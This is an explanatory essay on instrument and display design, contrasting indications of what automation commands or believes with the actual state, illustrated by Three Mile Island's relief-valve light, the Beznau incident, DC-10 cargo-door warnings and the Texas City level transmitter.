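# Displays that report what the automation believes rather than the actual state of the world

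## What an indicator can report: commands, measurements, estimates and predictions

An indication is any light, number, picture or text that tells a person about the state of a machine or of the world around it. People who run power stations, chemical plants, ships and airliners depend on indications because they can't see most of the equipment, and people who hand work to AI systems depend on them for a similar reason. An indication may come from a wire, a sensor or a calculation, and problems start when the reader is wrong about the source. A light marked "valve open" looks the same whether it comes on because a sensor on the valve has tripped, because a computer has worked out that the valve is probably open, or only because somebody ordered the valve to open. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators thought a light showed the valve's actual position when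 it showed only what the valve had been ordered to do.

### One valve, five states

A tank of water has a pipe at the bottom and a valve in the pipe. Inside the valve, a disk on the end of a metal stem blocks the flow. When a controller sends current through a coil, the coil lifts the stem and disk, and water runs out. When the current stops, a spring pushes the disk back into its seat. Even this simple device has five states that a display might show.

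- The *actual state* is how the valve is, whatever any instrument shows. The disk is in its seat, or clear of it, or somewhere in between.
- The *commanded state* is what the controller has told the valve to be. While current flows to the coil, the commanded state is "open", even if the coil burned out last week.
- The *measured state* is what a sensor reports. A switch beside the stem gives one measured state and a flow meter in the pipe gives another, and the two can differ.
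- The *estimated state* is what the automation infers from measurements, commands and its own model of the equipment. A controller with no sensor on the valve might know that it sent the current, read that the tank's level is falling, and calculate that a tank falls at about that rate when the valve is open. It then stores "open" and acts accordingly.
- The *predicted state* is what the automation expects to be true after an action, for instance that the tank will be half empty ten minutes after the valve opens.

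The estimated state is also called the automation's *belief*. The word is shorthand for the value that a program stores and acts on, and does not imply that something like a valve controller has a mind.

### Two ways to wire a lamp

A designer who wants a lamp to light when a valve is open can cheaply run it off the current that drives the valve's coil, or can put a switch on the valve. The US Department of Energy training handbook *Instrumentation and Control Module 5 Position Indicators* describes the usual kinds of switch. A limit switch is often a push-button. An extension on the valve stem presses it at the end of the stem's travel and completes a circuit, and a spring breaks the circuit when the extension moves off. A reed switch uses thin iron strips that close when a magnet on the stem comes near. Reed switches are simpler and more reliable than limit switches, but they do jam. Wherever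 the valve is, the lamp stays lit if the strips jam together and dark if they jam apart.

The table takes both lamps through each case. A lit lamp means "open".

| What happens | Command | Actual state | Lamp wired to the signal | Lamp wired to the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Open | Open | Lit | Lit |
| Everything works | Shut | Shut | Dark | Dark |
| Valve sticks open | Shut | Open | Dark (false) | Lit |
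| Valve sticks shut | Open | Shut | Lit (false) | Dark |
| Switch jams on | Shut | Shut | Dark | Lit (false) |
| Switch jams off | Open | Open | Lit | Dark (false) |

The signal lamp is correct whenever the valve responds to the command. Valves usually do, so an operator can watch such a lamp for years without seeing it give a wrong indication. It is wrong when the valve fails to respond, which is when the operator needs it. The lamp follows the current, so nothing that happens at the valve can change it, even if the valve is removed from the pipe.

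The switch lamp, unlike the signal lamp, depends on the valve, but the switch can also fail. If the valve sticks open or the switch jams on, the signal lamp is dark and the switch lamp is lit. An operator with both lamps can tell that something has broken, but not which part. An operator with only one of the lamps can't tell that anything has broken. If the valve sticks open after the switch has jammed off, both lamps are dark while water runs out of the tank.

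To confirm the valve's position, someone has to look at it or check something else it affects, such as the level in the tank. The Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1998) gives roughly this advice under the heading *Checking Remote Position Indicators*. Staff should check a valve in person unless radiation or another hazard prevents it. If they must rely on remote lights, they should compare them with process readings whenever possible, because a fault in the sensor, the transmission or the display can make a light wrong. The guide adds that some of these faults went unnoticed for a significant length of time.

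More elaborate sensors can also fail in ways that produce plausible readings. The handbook also describes a transformer whose output voltage varies smoothly with the position of the stem. If its main winding breaks, the reading goes to a fixed value that normally corresponds to a half-open valve. An operator who expected the valve to be moving could easily accept this reading.

Even a working switch senses only the stem's position, while the operator wants to know whether water is getting past the disk. The stem's position is a *proxy*, meaning a quantity sensed or shown in place of the one the operator needs, and a stem can come away from its disk. US federal regulations (eCFR) cite an alternative way of verifying position for valves "not susceptible to stem-disk separation", which implies that others are. The engineering code for nuclear plants requires staff to observe valves with remote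 indicators locally at least once every two years, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also wants plants to supplement the lights with flow meters or other instruments. The commission held a public meeting on these indication requirements in June 2021, according to its summary, so the issue is still a concern after decades of experience with valve lights.

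A proxy can also be mechanical. *Is this Valve Open?…or Closed?* (2006), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), showed a hand-operated valve with its handle across the pipe, which many people would read as closed. The valve's small position indicator lay along the pipe, which meant open. The handle was a wrench with a square collar that fitted in two positions. This setup was one cause of an incident that injured six people and did $13 million in damage.

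### Why the belief is worth showing

A display that showed only the best available measurements, without commands or estimates, would omit the estimate that the automation acts on. Even when that estimate is false, it is the best guide to what the automation will do next. Suppose the tank controller wrongly estimates that the valve has stuck shut, and its program opens a second valve whenever the first one sticks. An operator with a perfect view of the water, but not of the controller's estimate, would have no way to know that the second valve was about to open.

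The cognitive scientist Donald Norman made a broader version of this case in *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989). Many people at the time blamed accidents in high-risk industries on too much automation. Norman replied that the equipment generally worked well in normal conditions but gave the people in charge too little feedback. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached the limit of its correction. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In another case, which a captain reported to a NASA safety database in 1987, an autopilot was compensating for a fuel leak in one wing. The flight engineer grew suspicious because the level in tank 3 was dropping while he fed all three engines from tank 2. By the time the crew worked out what was happening, the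 aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

Early in both flights, an attitude display could have been accurate and still given the crew no sign of trouble. The crews needed to know how much control input the autopilot was commanding to hold that attitude.

In Norman's thought experiment, a captain hands control either to the autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. To the captain, both are a kind of automation. But a first officer who had to hold more and more correction would probably mention it, which would prompt the crew to look for a cause. This is persuasive, though it assumes that crew members talk to each other, and one of Norman's own cases shows what can happen when one doesn't. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer didn't realise, because this captain hardly ever answered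 callouts. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation during simulated approaches, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman took this as confirmation that the harm comes from a lack of communication, whether by a machine or a person.

The autopilots did give a visible cue. They work by moving the pilots' own controls, so anyone could have seen the control wheel turning. Norman acknowledged this but argued that a slowly turning wheel is a poor cue. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the second officer again missed the turning wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident. One informal run proves little, but it suggests that a warning in the training manual may not make up for a weak display.

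According to Norman, designers leave out feedback because "the automation itself doesn't need it". A control loop compares the desired state with the state its sensors report and corrects the difference. Once the loop works, the designer's task seems finished, and feedback for the human seems like an extra. Norman acknowledged that he had no general remedy. Any competent programmer could write a monitor for excessive rudder correction, but the next problem would involve a different system and a different anomaly. Alarms on every instrument, each with its own threshold, irritated crews about as much as they informed them.

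### Automation surprises

David Woods and Nadine Sarter studied airline crews and their automated cockpits through the 1990s, using simulator sessions, surveys and incident reports. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how crews come to be wrong about what the automation is set to do, and how the error comes to light. It may begin with a wrong entry, or when the system changes *mode*, the configuration that determines how it treats the pilots' inputs, because of its own internal logic or something its sensors have picked up. Nothing obvious happens at first. Later the aircraft flies past the point where the descent should have begun, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and the pilots ask why it is doing that. Woods and Sarter call this an *automation surprise*.

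Their most useful observation for a display designer is that crews generally seem to have discovered their mistake when the aircraft did something odd, rather than by reading the displays of the automation's status. By then it can be too late to recover. In their account, the risk is greatest when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, when the crew has gaps in its understanding of how the automation works, and when feedback about what the automation is doing and will do is weak "relative to the state of the world".

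Cockpits of the period already showed the current mode in short annunciations on the main flight display, but one pilot told the researchers that changes could always sneak in unless you stared at them. Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish the availability of data, which only means that it is present somewhere, from *observability*, which concerns the mental work needed to get meaning out of it. By their test, a good display helps people notice things they weren't looking for. Adding a light for each new problem tends to fail that test because each light competes with the others for attention.

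### Keeping belief and world apart

So a person who supervises automation needs to see both what it believes and the actual state of the world, clearly distinguished. A display that shows only the belief hides any error in it, while one that shows only measurements leaves the person surprised by what the automation does next. If the two are mixed without labels, the reader can mistake one for the other, which was the problem with the signal lamp.

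The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks in *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 human factors design standard, that an automated system keep its user informed of its mode, intent, function and output. It suggests giving users access to the raw data that the automation processes as one way to let them monitor it. It also wants users to be able to distinguish bad input from a fault in the automation. For example, a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft from two kinds of radar can fail because either radar is wrong or because the algorithm that combines their data is wrong, and a controller who sees only the final prediction can't tell which. The FAA was still sponsoring research on cockpit information when Sarter (2024) completed *Information Management on the Flight Deck of Highly Automated Aircraft*.

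An indicator's label can overstate what it shows. *Valve Status by Color symbol component* (2024) describes valve symbols in AVEVA's control-room software that use fill colours to show the requested status and the actual status. Showing both is sensible, but the "actual" status is at best a measured one, because the software can draw only the data it receives. A jammed switch would make the symbol show the wrong colour.

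Predictions are the hardest reports to check. Woods and Sarter wanted cockpit displays to show what should happen next and when, and cited the moving map, which lets pilots see how the flight will develop, as the model to copy. The FAA likewise asks that users be able to visualise the consequences of a decision, whether a person or the automation makes it. A *preview* is a display of this kind that shows, before an AI system acts, what the system plans to do or expects to happen as a result, whatever model produced the forecast. An operator who doubts a valve lamp can walk to the valve, but the result in a preview can't be measured until it happens. If the tank controller forecasts at ten o'clock that the tank will be half empty at ten past, the operator can check the present level, the command and the arithmetic straight away, but must wait until ten past to check the forecast level.

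## Tracing an indicator to its source: the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

The relief valve at Three Mile Island was inside the sealed reactor building, so nobody could go and look at it. The crew relied on a control-panel light that, like the signal lamp on the water tank, showed only the command sent to the valve. On the morning of March 28, 1979, the light was dark for more than two hours while the valve was open.

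### Following the wires

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurized water reactor, which cools its core with water kept under enough pressure that it doesn't boil. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, held the pressure steady. A pilot-operated relief valve on top of the pressurizer let steam out when the pressure rose too high. The steam went down a drain pipe to a tank on the floor of the containment building. If the relief valve stuck open, the operators could stop the flow by closing a backup called the *block valve* from the control room.

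Tracing an indication means starting at the lamp and asking what makes it light, then what causes that, and so on until the trail reaches either the equipment in question or a dead end. For this light, the trail goes roughly as follows.

1. The lamp lights when the circuit that opens the relief valve has power.
2. The circuit has power when a controller switches it on.
3. The controller switches it on when the coolant pressure is too high, and off again when the pressure has dropped.

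The lamp's signal ultimately came from a pressure reading, with no input from the valve itself, so the lamp showed only the commanded state. A dark lamp meant that the pressure had fallen far enough for the controller to stop signaling the valve to open.

Drawings can be out of date, so the trace is worth confirming with a test in which the valve's actual position differs from the commanded one. With the plant cold and the pressure off, a technician could hold the valve open and cut its power. If the lamp goes dark while the valve is still open, it is showing the command rather than the valve's position.

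The original control room had no light for the relief valve. The valve failed open during startup testing, about a year before the accident, and the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, added a light in response. But the light could not show whether the valve had stayed open after the power went off.

The panel presented the light as an indicator of the relief valve's position, lit for open and dark for shut. A label such as "power to open relief valve" would have been accurate. The crew still could not have determined the valve's position from the light, but the label might have prompted one of them to ask about it.

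### Two hours and 22 minutes

At 36 seconds past four in the morning, a pump that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators removed heat from the reactor's coolant, so without feedwater the coolant grew hotter and expanded. When the pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi), about 100 psi above normal, the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down. After that, its fuel produced heat only from radioactive decay.

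The pressure then fell. Thirteen seconds into the accident it was down to 2,205 psi, the point at which the valve should have closed. The controller cut the power and the light went out, but the valve stayed open.

At 6:22, the operators closed the block valve, 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, more than a third of the system's capacity. It left through the relief valve and the let-down system, piping that the operators were using to drain water because they thought there was too much. Later analysis suggested that as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core was out of the water at one stage, and that parts of it may have reached 3,500 to 4,000°F or more.

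### The readings that contradicted the light

The most direct contrary evidence was the temperature of the drain pipe, which was recorded as high as 285°F. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the relief valve was open, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F.

One reason for the crew to discount the high temperature reading was that the pipe normally ran hot, because the relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly before the accident. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, told the Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry, that earlier logs showed about 198°F and that he remembered readings just over 200°F. Under the 130°F rule, the crew should already have shut the block valve. Because the pipe was routinely hotter than that limit, a reading above it no longer worked as a warning.

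Zewe also knew that the valve had opened, so he expected the pipe to take time to cool. He remembered a reading of around 230°F. Leftover heat was a fair explanation in the first few minutes, but if it was correct, the temperature should have been falling. A display that plotted the temperature from when the valve should have closed would have let the crew check whether it was falling.

The drain tank was also filling, but its gauges were on a panel behind the main console, where the operators couldn't see them from their normal positions. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump, the low point where leaks in the containment building collect. Four minutes later, pressure burst a disc on the drain tank, as designed, and more water ran onto the floor.

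The crew responded carefully to the water. Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, took a call from another building about an instrument showing more than six feet of water in the sump. He checked the control room computer and got the same reading. He recommended stopping the sump pumps because he didn't know where the water was coming from and it might be radioactive. But nobody connected the water to the relief valve, probably in part because the dark light had already led them to rule that valve out.

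The pressurizer level reading did the most harm. No gauge showed the water level in the reactor itself, so the operators used the pressurizer level to judge how much water was in the whole system. The gauge correctly showed the level rising, but it was rising because the coolant was starting to boil and steam bubbles in the reactor were pushing water up into the pressurizer. The crew wrongly concluded that the system had plenty of water, which is what a rising level usually meant.

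They acted on that conclusion. Two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically and began injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute. About two and a half minutes later, Frederick shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained to keep the system from "going solid", or filling completely with water, because the pressure is then hard to control. They should have recognized from the falling pressure and steady coolant temperature that they had a leak.

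When George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45, he noticed that the pressurizer's water level was above the top of its range while the pressure was low. He told the commission he had never seen that combination before. The crew hadn't seen it either, in the plant or in the simulator.

The operators had to notice all these readings while more than 100 alarms went off within minutes. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were always lit, even on ordinary days. Craig Faust, the other operator, said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

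### The light, the training and the procedures

The false light alone did not destroy the core. Even with the relief valve open, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. Their mistake came from training that made a full system seem more dangerous than a leaking one. The procedures were also partly to blame, since the crew were used to exceeding a temperature limit that should have led them to close the block valve.

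But the light mattered a good deal. A crew that knew the relief valve was open could have stopped the leak with one switch, without working out why the level and pressure readings conflicted. EPRI's *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position* (1980), a study for the US power industry's research institute, concluded that a quick and reliable indication would have led the operators to isolate the valve early. This judgement about what people would have done can't be proved, but another set of lights in the same control room gives it some support.

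Two valves that should have been open were blocking the emergency supply of water to the steam generators, and two lights correctly showed them closed. An operator who checked the emergency pumps 14 seconds into the accident missed both lights. A maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why he missed the other. At eight minutes, Faust scanned the panel, saw that the valves were closed and opened them. The accurate lights didn't help until somebody noticed them, but then the fault was easy to fix. The relief-valve light could not have helped Faust in the same way, because it didn't show whether that valve was actually open or closed.

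The crew does not seem to have eventually closed the block valve because of an instrument reading. Leland Rogers, the reactor supplier's site representative, recalled asking about the valve on a conference call shortly after six. Frederick testified on one occasion that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, and on another that he and the other operators could think of nothing else to do.

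The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first addressed training and procedures, which a plant can change faster than its wiring. NRC *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), issued to plants with Westinghouse reactors 17 days after the accident, required them to tell staff not to act on a single indication when others could confirm it. The plants also had to list the indications that would reveal an open relief valve, such as drain-pipe temperature and drain-tank pressure, and direct operators to close the block valve if the relief valve stuck open.

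### A stuck valve at Beznau, 1974

A similar failure at Beznau Unit 1 in Switzerland ended much sooner. On August 20, 1974, one of the plant's two turbines tripped, the pressure rose and both relief valves opened. One closed 11 seconds later, but the other stayed open because its cast-iron yoke had broken at a hidden flaw. Westinghouse engineers wrote an internal report on the incident, which Ross later sent to US reactor operators on behalf of the NRC (*Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences*, 1979).

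As at Three Mile Island, the coolant at Beznau boiled and the pressurizer level rose, in this case past 100%. But an operator at Beznau closed the isolation valve, which did the same job as Three Mile Island's block valve. Westinghouse heard by word of mouth that this was two to three minutes after the trip. It may have been later, because the recorded level was off the scale for three to five minutes and fell only after the operator closed the valve. Even the latest time that fits this record is about eight minutes after the relief valves opened, compared with 142 minutes at Three Mile Island.

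The Beznau control room reportedly had a mechanical indicator of the relief valve's position, so the crew only had to look at it. If so, this is close to a natural experiment on the value of a true position indicator. But the evidence is thin. Westinghouse's sequence of events records that the operator closed the isolation valve, but not what prompted him. Westinghouse's engineers also recommended new alarms to show whether each relief valve had opened. That would be slightly odd if the control room already had a clear indicator, although an alarm attracts attention in a way that an indicator may not.

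Engineers recommended these two alarms just after examining a broken relief valve. A pressure signal would have triggered the first alarm, and a second signal, calculated from the pressure, would have triggered the other. The same signals told the valves to open. Wired as described, each alarm would have been another indication of the commanded state, sounding when its valve received a command whether or not the valve moved.

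The incident also shows why a trace or test has to cover the whole circuit. The pressure had risen so far at Beznau because a set of steam valves failed to open, reportedly due to a wrong wiring connection. After maintenance, technicians had tested the control circuit in two halves, and both passed because the fault was where the halves joined.

In the NRC staff memo *Additional Precursor Event*, Lanning (1979) noted that people could have learned from the event at Beznau how the pressurizer level behaves when a relief valve sticks open. He wanted to find out whether Westinghouse had told the NRC or its own customers about it. The NRC sent the report to US plants in September 1979, about six months after the accident at Three Mile Island.

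### How much a dark light tells the operator

A short calculation, starting from the chance that a relief valve sticks open, shows how little the crew learned when the light went out. *Comments On Safety / Relief Valve Position Monitors* (Renberger, 1980), a letter from a utility in Washington State, cites a figure from NUREG-0578, an NRC report on the lessons of the accident. In pressurized water reactors, relief valves had failed to close properly in five known cases out of about 230 actuations, a chance of about 2.2%, or odds of 1 to 45.

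To update these odds after a new reading, multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

*odds after the reading = odds before × (chance of this reading if the valve is open ÷ chance of this reading if it is shut)*

Assume that the valve itself sticks and that the controller cuts the power properly. The light then goes out every time, whether the valve closes or not. The ratio is 1 ÷ 1, so the chance of an open valve is 2.2% before the light goes out and 2.2% after. (The light would have some value if the controller failed to cut the power, because it would stay lit.)

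A sensor that detects flow through the valve could replace the light. If it detected 95% of stuck valves and gave a false alarm for 2% of valves that had shut (both figures are illustrative), the ratio when it showed flow would be 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5. The table applies the light and the sensor to 230 occasions on which a valve should close.

| Indication | Valves stuck open | Valves shut | Chance that the valve is open |
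|---|---|---|---|
| Light goes out | 5 | 225 | 2.2% |
| Sensor shows flow | 4.75 | 4.5 | 51% |
| Sensor shows no flow | 0.25 | 220.5 | 0.1% |

Even with a fairly good sensor, the chance that the valve is stuck after an alarm is only about 51%, because valves shut properly far more often than they stick. That figure is imprecise because it is based on only five failures. The true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%, which would put the chance of a stuck valve after an alarm between roughly 25% and 71%.

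A 51% chance is enough to act on, because closing the block valve does little harm. Westinghouse's report on Beznau found no safety problem in running that plant with one relief valve closed off, since the automatic shutdown and separate safety valves still protected it from high pressure. If leaving a stuck valve open is more than 45 times as bad as closing the block valve needlessly, then closing it makes sense even at a 2.2% chance, with no sensor. The crew could have closed it at any point in the first minute, but the light made that seem unnecessary.

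### Listening for steam

After the accident, the NRC required every plant with an operating licence, and every applicant for one, to have control-room indicators showing the actual positions of relief and safety valves. The NRC's *Task II.D* lists this requirement as item II.D.3 of the agency's action plan. The NRC clarified the item in NUREG-0737, published in November 1980.

Many utilities met the requirement with acoustic monitors, which are vibration sensors mounted on the outside of a valve or its discharge pipe. An open valve is much noisier than a shut one because steam is rushing through it. EPRI had been testing the method before the accident to help plan maintenance, and afterwards extended the tests to six types of safety and relief valve. Its contractor recorded background noise at two nuclear plants and then the noise of valves opening and closing, mostly on test stands.

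Open valves produced signals 100 to 1,000 times stronger than shut ones. In one plant test, the instruments immediately showed that a relief valve had not closed completely and was leaking. Operators want to know whether coolant is escaping, and this indication comes close to showing that. It traces back from the lamp to the sensor, then to the vibrating pipe and the steam inside it.

The large difference in signal between an open and a shut valve makes it easy to set a threshold, as long as the sensor works. EPRI's tests measured how loud the valves were but not how well the sensors would withstand years of heat and radiation inside a reactor building, and sensor durability turned out to be a weak point.

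Renberger's letter of April 1980 shows what industry would accept. He agreed that indirect indications could mislead, "as was the case at TMI-2", and wanted direct indication in the control room. But he objected to a draft NRC guide that would have made the monitors "safety grade", with strict rules on quality, power supply and resistance to earthquakes and harsh conditions. He called this "too strict, too expensive, unnecessary" and feared that it would stop acoustic monitors from improving. He argued that operators could still rely on safety-grade readings such as coolant pressure, containment pressure and water level if a monitor failed.

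The crew at Three Mile Island had readings of that kind and misread them, which weakens this argument. They needed the valve indicator because the other evidence was hard to interpret. Still, Renberger's own design had good features. He proposed an alarm for any valve that stayed open longer than 30 seconds. It would have gone off within the first minute of the accident, though among 100 other alarms. He also wanted the monitor and the backup readings to have separate power supplies, so that no single failure could remove every indication.

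Owners of boiling-water reactors later went further and asked to drop the requirement. In these reactors, water boils in the reactor vessel, and relief valves release steam into a large pool. The BWR Owners' Group argued in *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004) that a stuck valve is a mild event in such a plant. The normal feedwater supply keeps the core covered, and the pool warms up. Instruments built to a higher standard than the valve monitors already measure reactor pressure and pool temperature, and the emergency procedures rely mainly on those instruments.

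The owners also reported that acoustic monitors had performed poorly at many plants. A replacement could cost more than $400,000, and the work exposed staff to radiation. One plant gave up on acoustic monitoring and spent more than $2.5 million on sensors that measure the valve's position with a transformer. Another had to shut down because its monitors weren't working.

Pham (2004), in *Summary of Meeting Held on November 10, 2004*, records that the owners discussed the plan with NRC staff a month before they submitted it. The request presents the owners' case and does not show that the NRC accepted their argument. But by then, revised NRC specifications had let many of these plants drop the requirement to shut down when the indicators fail. Several owners planned to keep their monitors whatever the NRC decided, because they found them useful in normal operation.

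Their case is weaker where it relies on temperature sensors in the discharge pipes as another way to tell whether a valve is open, because Zewe had a similar reading in 1979 and explained it away. Their stronger point is that the crew of a boiling-water reactor must shut it down if the pool exceeds its temperature limit, whatever they believe about the valve.

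## Sensing the state itself and showing it beside the command

The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island had no connection to the valve. The cargo-door warning light on the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 airliner had a switch on the door, but it stayed dark on two flights whose doors weren't secure. Besides adding a sensor, the designer has to choose what it touches and how to show its reading next to the command.

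### The DC-10 cargo door

The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outward, so the pressure inside the aircraft pushed it toward opening. To close it, a ground worker first ran an electric motor that drove four hooked latches around rollers on the door sill. The motor had to push the latch linkage *over center*, slightly past the point where its arms line up, so that pressure on the door would hold the latches shut. The worker then closed a handle on the outside of the door, which did three things:

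- It slid a tube carrying four lockpins, so that one pin blocked each latch from opening.
- It closed a small vent door. While the vent was open, the aircraft couldn't build up dangerous pressure.
- It operated a switch that turned off a warning light in the cockpit.

A latch that stopped short would block its pin. The designers expected this to jam the handle, which would leave the vent open and the light on. That works only if the linkage between the handle and the pins is too stiff to bend.

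At Detroit on June 12, 1972, low voltage to the motor left the door latches of an American Airlines DC-10 short of over center. The agent closing the door couldn't move the handle with normal force, so he pushed it with his knee. The handle went in, but the vent door sat slightly crooked. He pointed this out to a mechanic, who released the aircraft anyway. The flight engineer later said the warning light never came on during taxi or flight. The door blew out at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables that ran through it. The crew managed to land, and all 67 people on board survived.

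The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained why the warning light was off in *American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973). In a test by the manufacturer, about 120 pounds of force closed the handle with the lockpins still out of place. The force bent the mechanism, and the end of the bent lock tube pressed on the arm of the warning switch, which had to move less than an eighth of an inch. Forcing the handle closed could therefore also turn off the light, and the NTSB found that this had happened at Detroit.

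The switch measured the actual position of only one end of a tube, but the crew needed to know whether four latches were secure. Because the handle moved the pins, the vent and the switch, one bent linkage could make all three indications wrong at once. The crooked vent door was the only visible sign of trouble, and it helped only if a mechanic knew what it meant.

On March 3, 1974, another DC-10 lost the same door after leaving Paris, and all 346 people on board died. McDonnell Douglas had already designed a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle. Maintenance records showed the plate as fitted, but investigators found it missing. According to the FAA, someone had also set the lockpins 1.6 mm too short to engage even when the latches were fully closed, and had set the warning switch so that the light went out too early. The door had a window for checking the pins, but nobody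 looked through it, and the French commission of inquiry thought it too small for an easy check.

The worker who closed the door remembered nothing unusual. The French commission concluded that the handle could have gone down without abnormal force, presumably because pins that stopped short couldn't collide with the latches. The FAA reports this finding, but elsewhere in the same account it suspects that the worker forced the handle. If the commission was right, the worker at Paris had even less warning than the agent at Detroit, who felt the handle resist.

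The maintenance record was also a false indication, since it showed a repair that nobody had finished. After Windsor, the FAA drafted a mandatory order to modify the doors but let the manufacturer run a voluntary campaign instead. The FAA now doubts that an order would have saved the Paris flight, because the paperwork already showed the work as complete.

### What the rules now ask of a door indicator

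In 1980, the FAA changed its door rule to require that new designs with outward-opening doors give the crew a way to inspect the locking mechanism directly and a cockpit warning that was unlikely to show a false "locked". The designs also needed a means to stop the cabin from pressurizing if a door wasn't locked. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *AC 25.783-1* (1986), added that people should generally be able to see each individual lock.

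Accidents continued, including the crash of a DC-9 freighter in Texas in March 1989. The external markings for "latched" and "locked" were in the wrong place, so the first officer thought he had secured the cargo door. The door had two warning switches, but one was faulty, and according to the FAA account, the wiring let that one fault disable the whole warning, so the second switch provided no backup.

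The FAA tightened the rule again in 2004 and explained how to meet it in *Fuselage Doors and Hatches* (2005). A lock must not be able to reach its locked position unless the latch is latched. Designers should allow for handle forces of up to 300 pounds, two and a half times the force in the Windsor test. If the door has a vent panel, the panel's linkage should monitor every lock. The chance of a false "closed, latched and locked" indication in the cockpit must not exceed 1 in 100,000.

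The direct visual check has to be independent of the cockpit warning and more reliable. Airlines may sometimes dispatch an aircraft with the warning still showing, and then the person looking at the locks makes the decision. The FAA wants that person to see whether the locks are engaged "without the need for any deductive processes". The agency also keeps pressure prevention as a separate safeguard, because crews have sometimes missed a correct warning.

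All this makes the door more expensive, because each latch on an outward-opening pressurized door needs its own lock and each lock needs monitoring. Every adjustable part is also something a mechanic can set wrongly, as happened in the Paris crash. The FAA therefore calls for keeping in-service adjustments to a minimum and marking them clearly.

### A level reading outside its range: Texas City

A sensor can also mislead when it is in direct contact with what it is meant to measure. On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower while its level transmitter showed the liquid level falling. Flammable liquid escaped through the relief system and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) explains in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) what the transmitter had been measuring.

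The tower was 170 feet tall. The transmitter covered a span of about 5 feet within the bottom 9 feet, where the liquid normally stood. It worked by weighing a *displacer*, a solid body that hangs in the liquid. As the liquid rises around the displacer, it supports more of the displacer's weight, and the transmitter converts the change into a level. Roughly:

*reading = 100% × fraction of the displacer under liquid × (specific gravity of the liquid ÷ specific gravity at which a covered displacer reads 100%)*

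Specific gravity is a liquid's density relative to that of water. Once liquid covers the displacer, the submerged fraction stays at 1 however much more liquid goes in, so the reading depends only on the liquid's density.

In the CSB's tests, the covered transmitter read 100% at a specific gravity of about 0.705. By early afternoon the liquid at the base of the tower had reached about 300°F and its specific gravity had fallen to about 0.55. Dividing 0.55 by 0.705 gives 78%, which is what the transmitter showed shortly before the tower overflowed. As the operators heated the tower, the liquid became less dense and the reading fell, so the transmitter was in effect giving a rough indication of temperature.

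| Time | Transmitter reading | Level the reading implied | Level the CSB calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift stops filling | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The transmitter's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower handled a different liquid, and technicians didn't normally receive it. If the transmitter had been set correctly for hot liquid, it should have read 100% or more all morning. That would have been a much better indication, although it still couldn't have shown whether the level was 10 feet or 158.

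The falling reading looked normal to the operator at the control board, who expected the level to drop as the tower heated up. He thought the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range. But a displacer reading can fall back into range while the liquid is far above that range. A display could guard against this by marking the value when it reaches the top of its range and keeping the mark until somebody confirms the level another way.

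He had little else to check it against. The sight glass, a window for seeing the level, had for years been too dirty to read. A separate high-level alarm failed because its parts were worn and misaligned. The transmitter's alarm came on at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on, but crews regularly ran the tower above that alarm's set point during startups.

The operator had also shut the valve that let liquid out of the bottom of the tower. A flow meter still showed more than 4,000 barrels a day leaving, though the CSB thinks there was probably no flow. Here the command was a better guide than the measurement. A display that put "valve shut" next to "4,100 barrels a day" would have shown that one of them was wrong.

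Comparing the flows in and out could also have shown that the level reading was wrong. The pumps were sending in 20,000 barrels a day, and liquid didn't start leaving until 12:59 p.m., so about 2,500 barrels went into the unit in three hours. Even after subtracting the false outflow reading, the operator would have calculated a gain of nearly 16,000 barrels a day. But the screen that showed the outflow didn't also show the feed.

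Comparing pressure gauges at the top and bottom of the tower could have measured the liquid over the tower's whole height. Liquid 158 feet deep, with an assumed average specific gravity of 0.6, would add about 41 pounds per square inch (psi) at the bottom. If the tower had really held 7.9 feet of hot liquid, the difference would have been about 2 psi. In *What Caused the Three Mile Island Accident?*, the control engineer Liptak (2009) proposed a similar sensor for that reactor, to measure the weight of the water column instead of its height.

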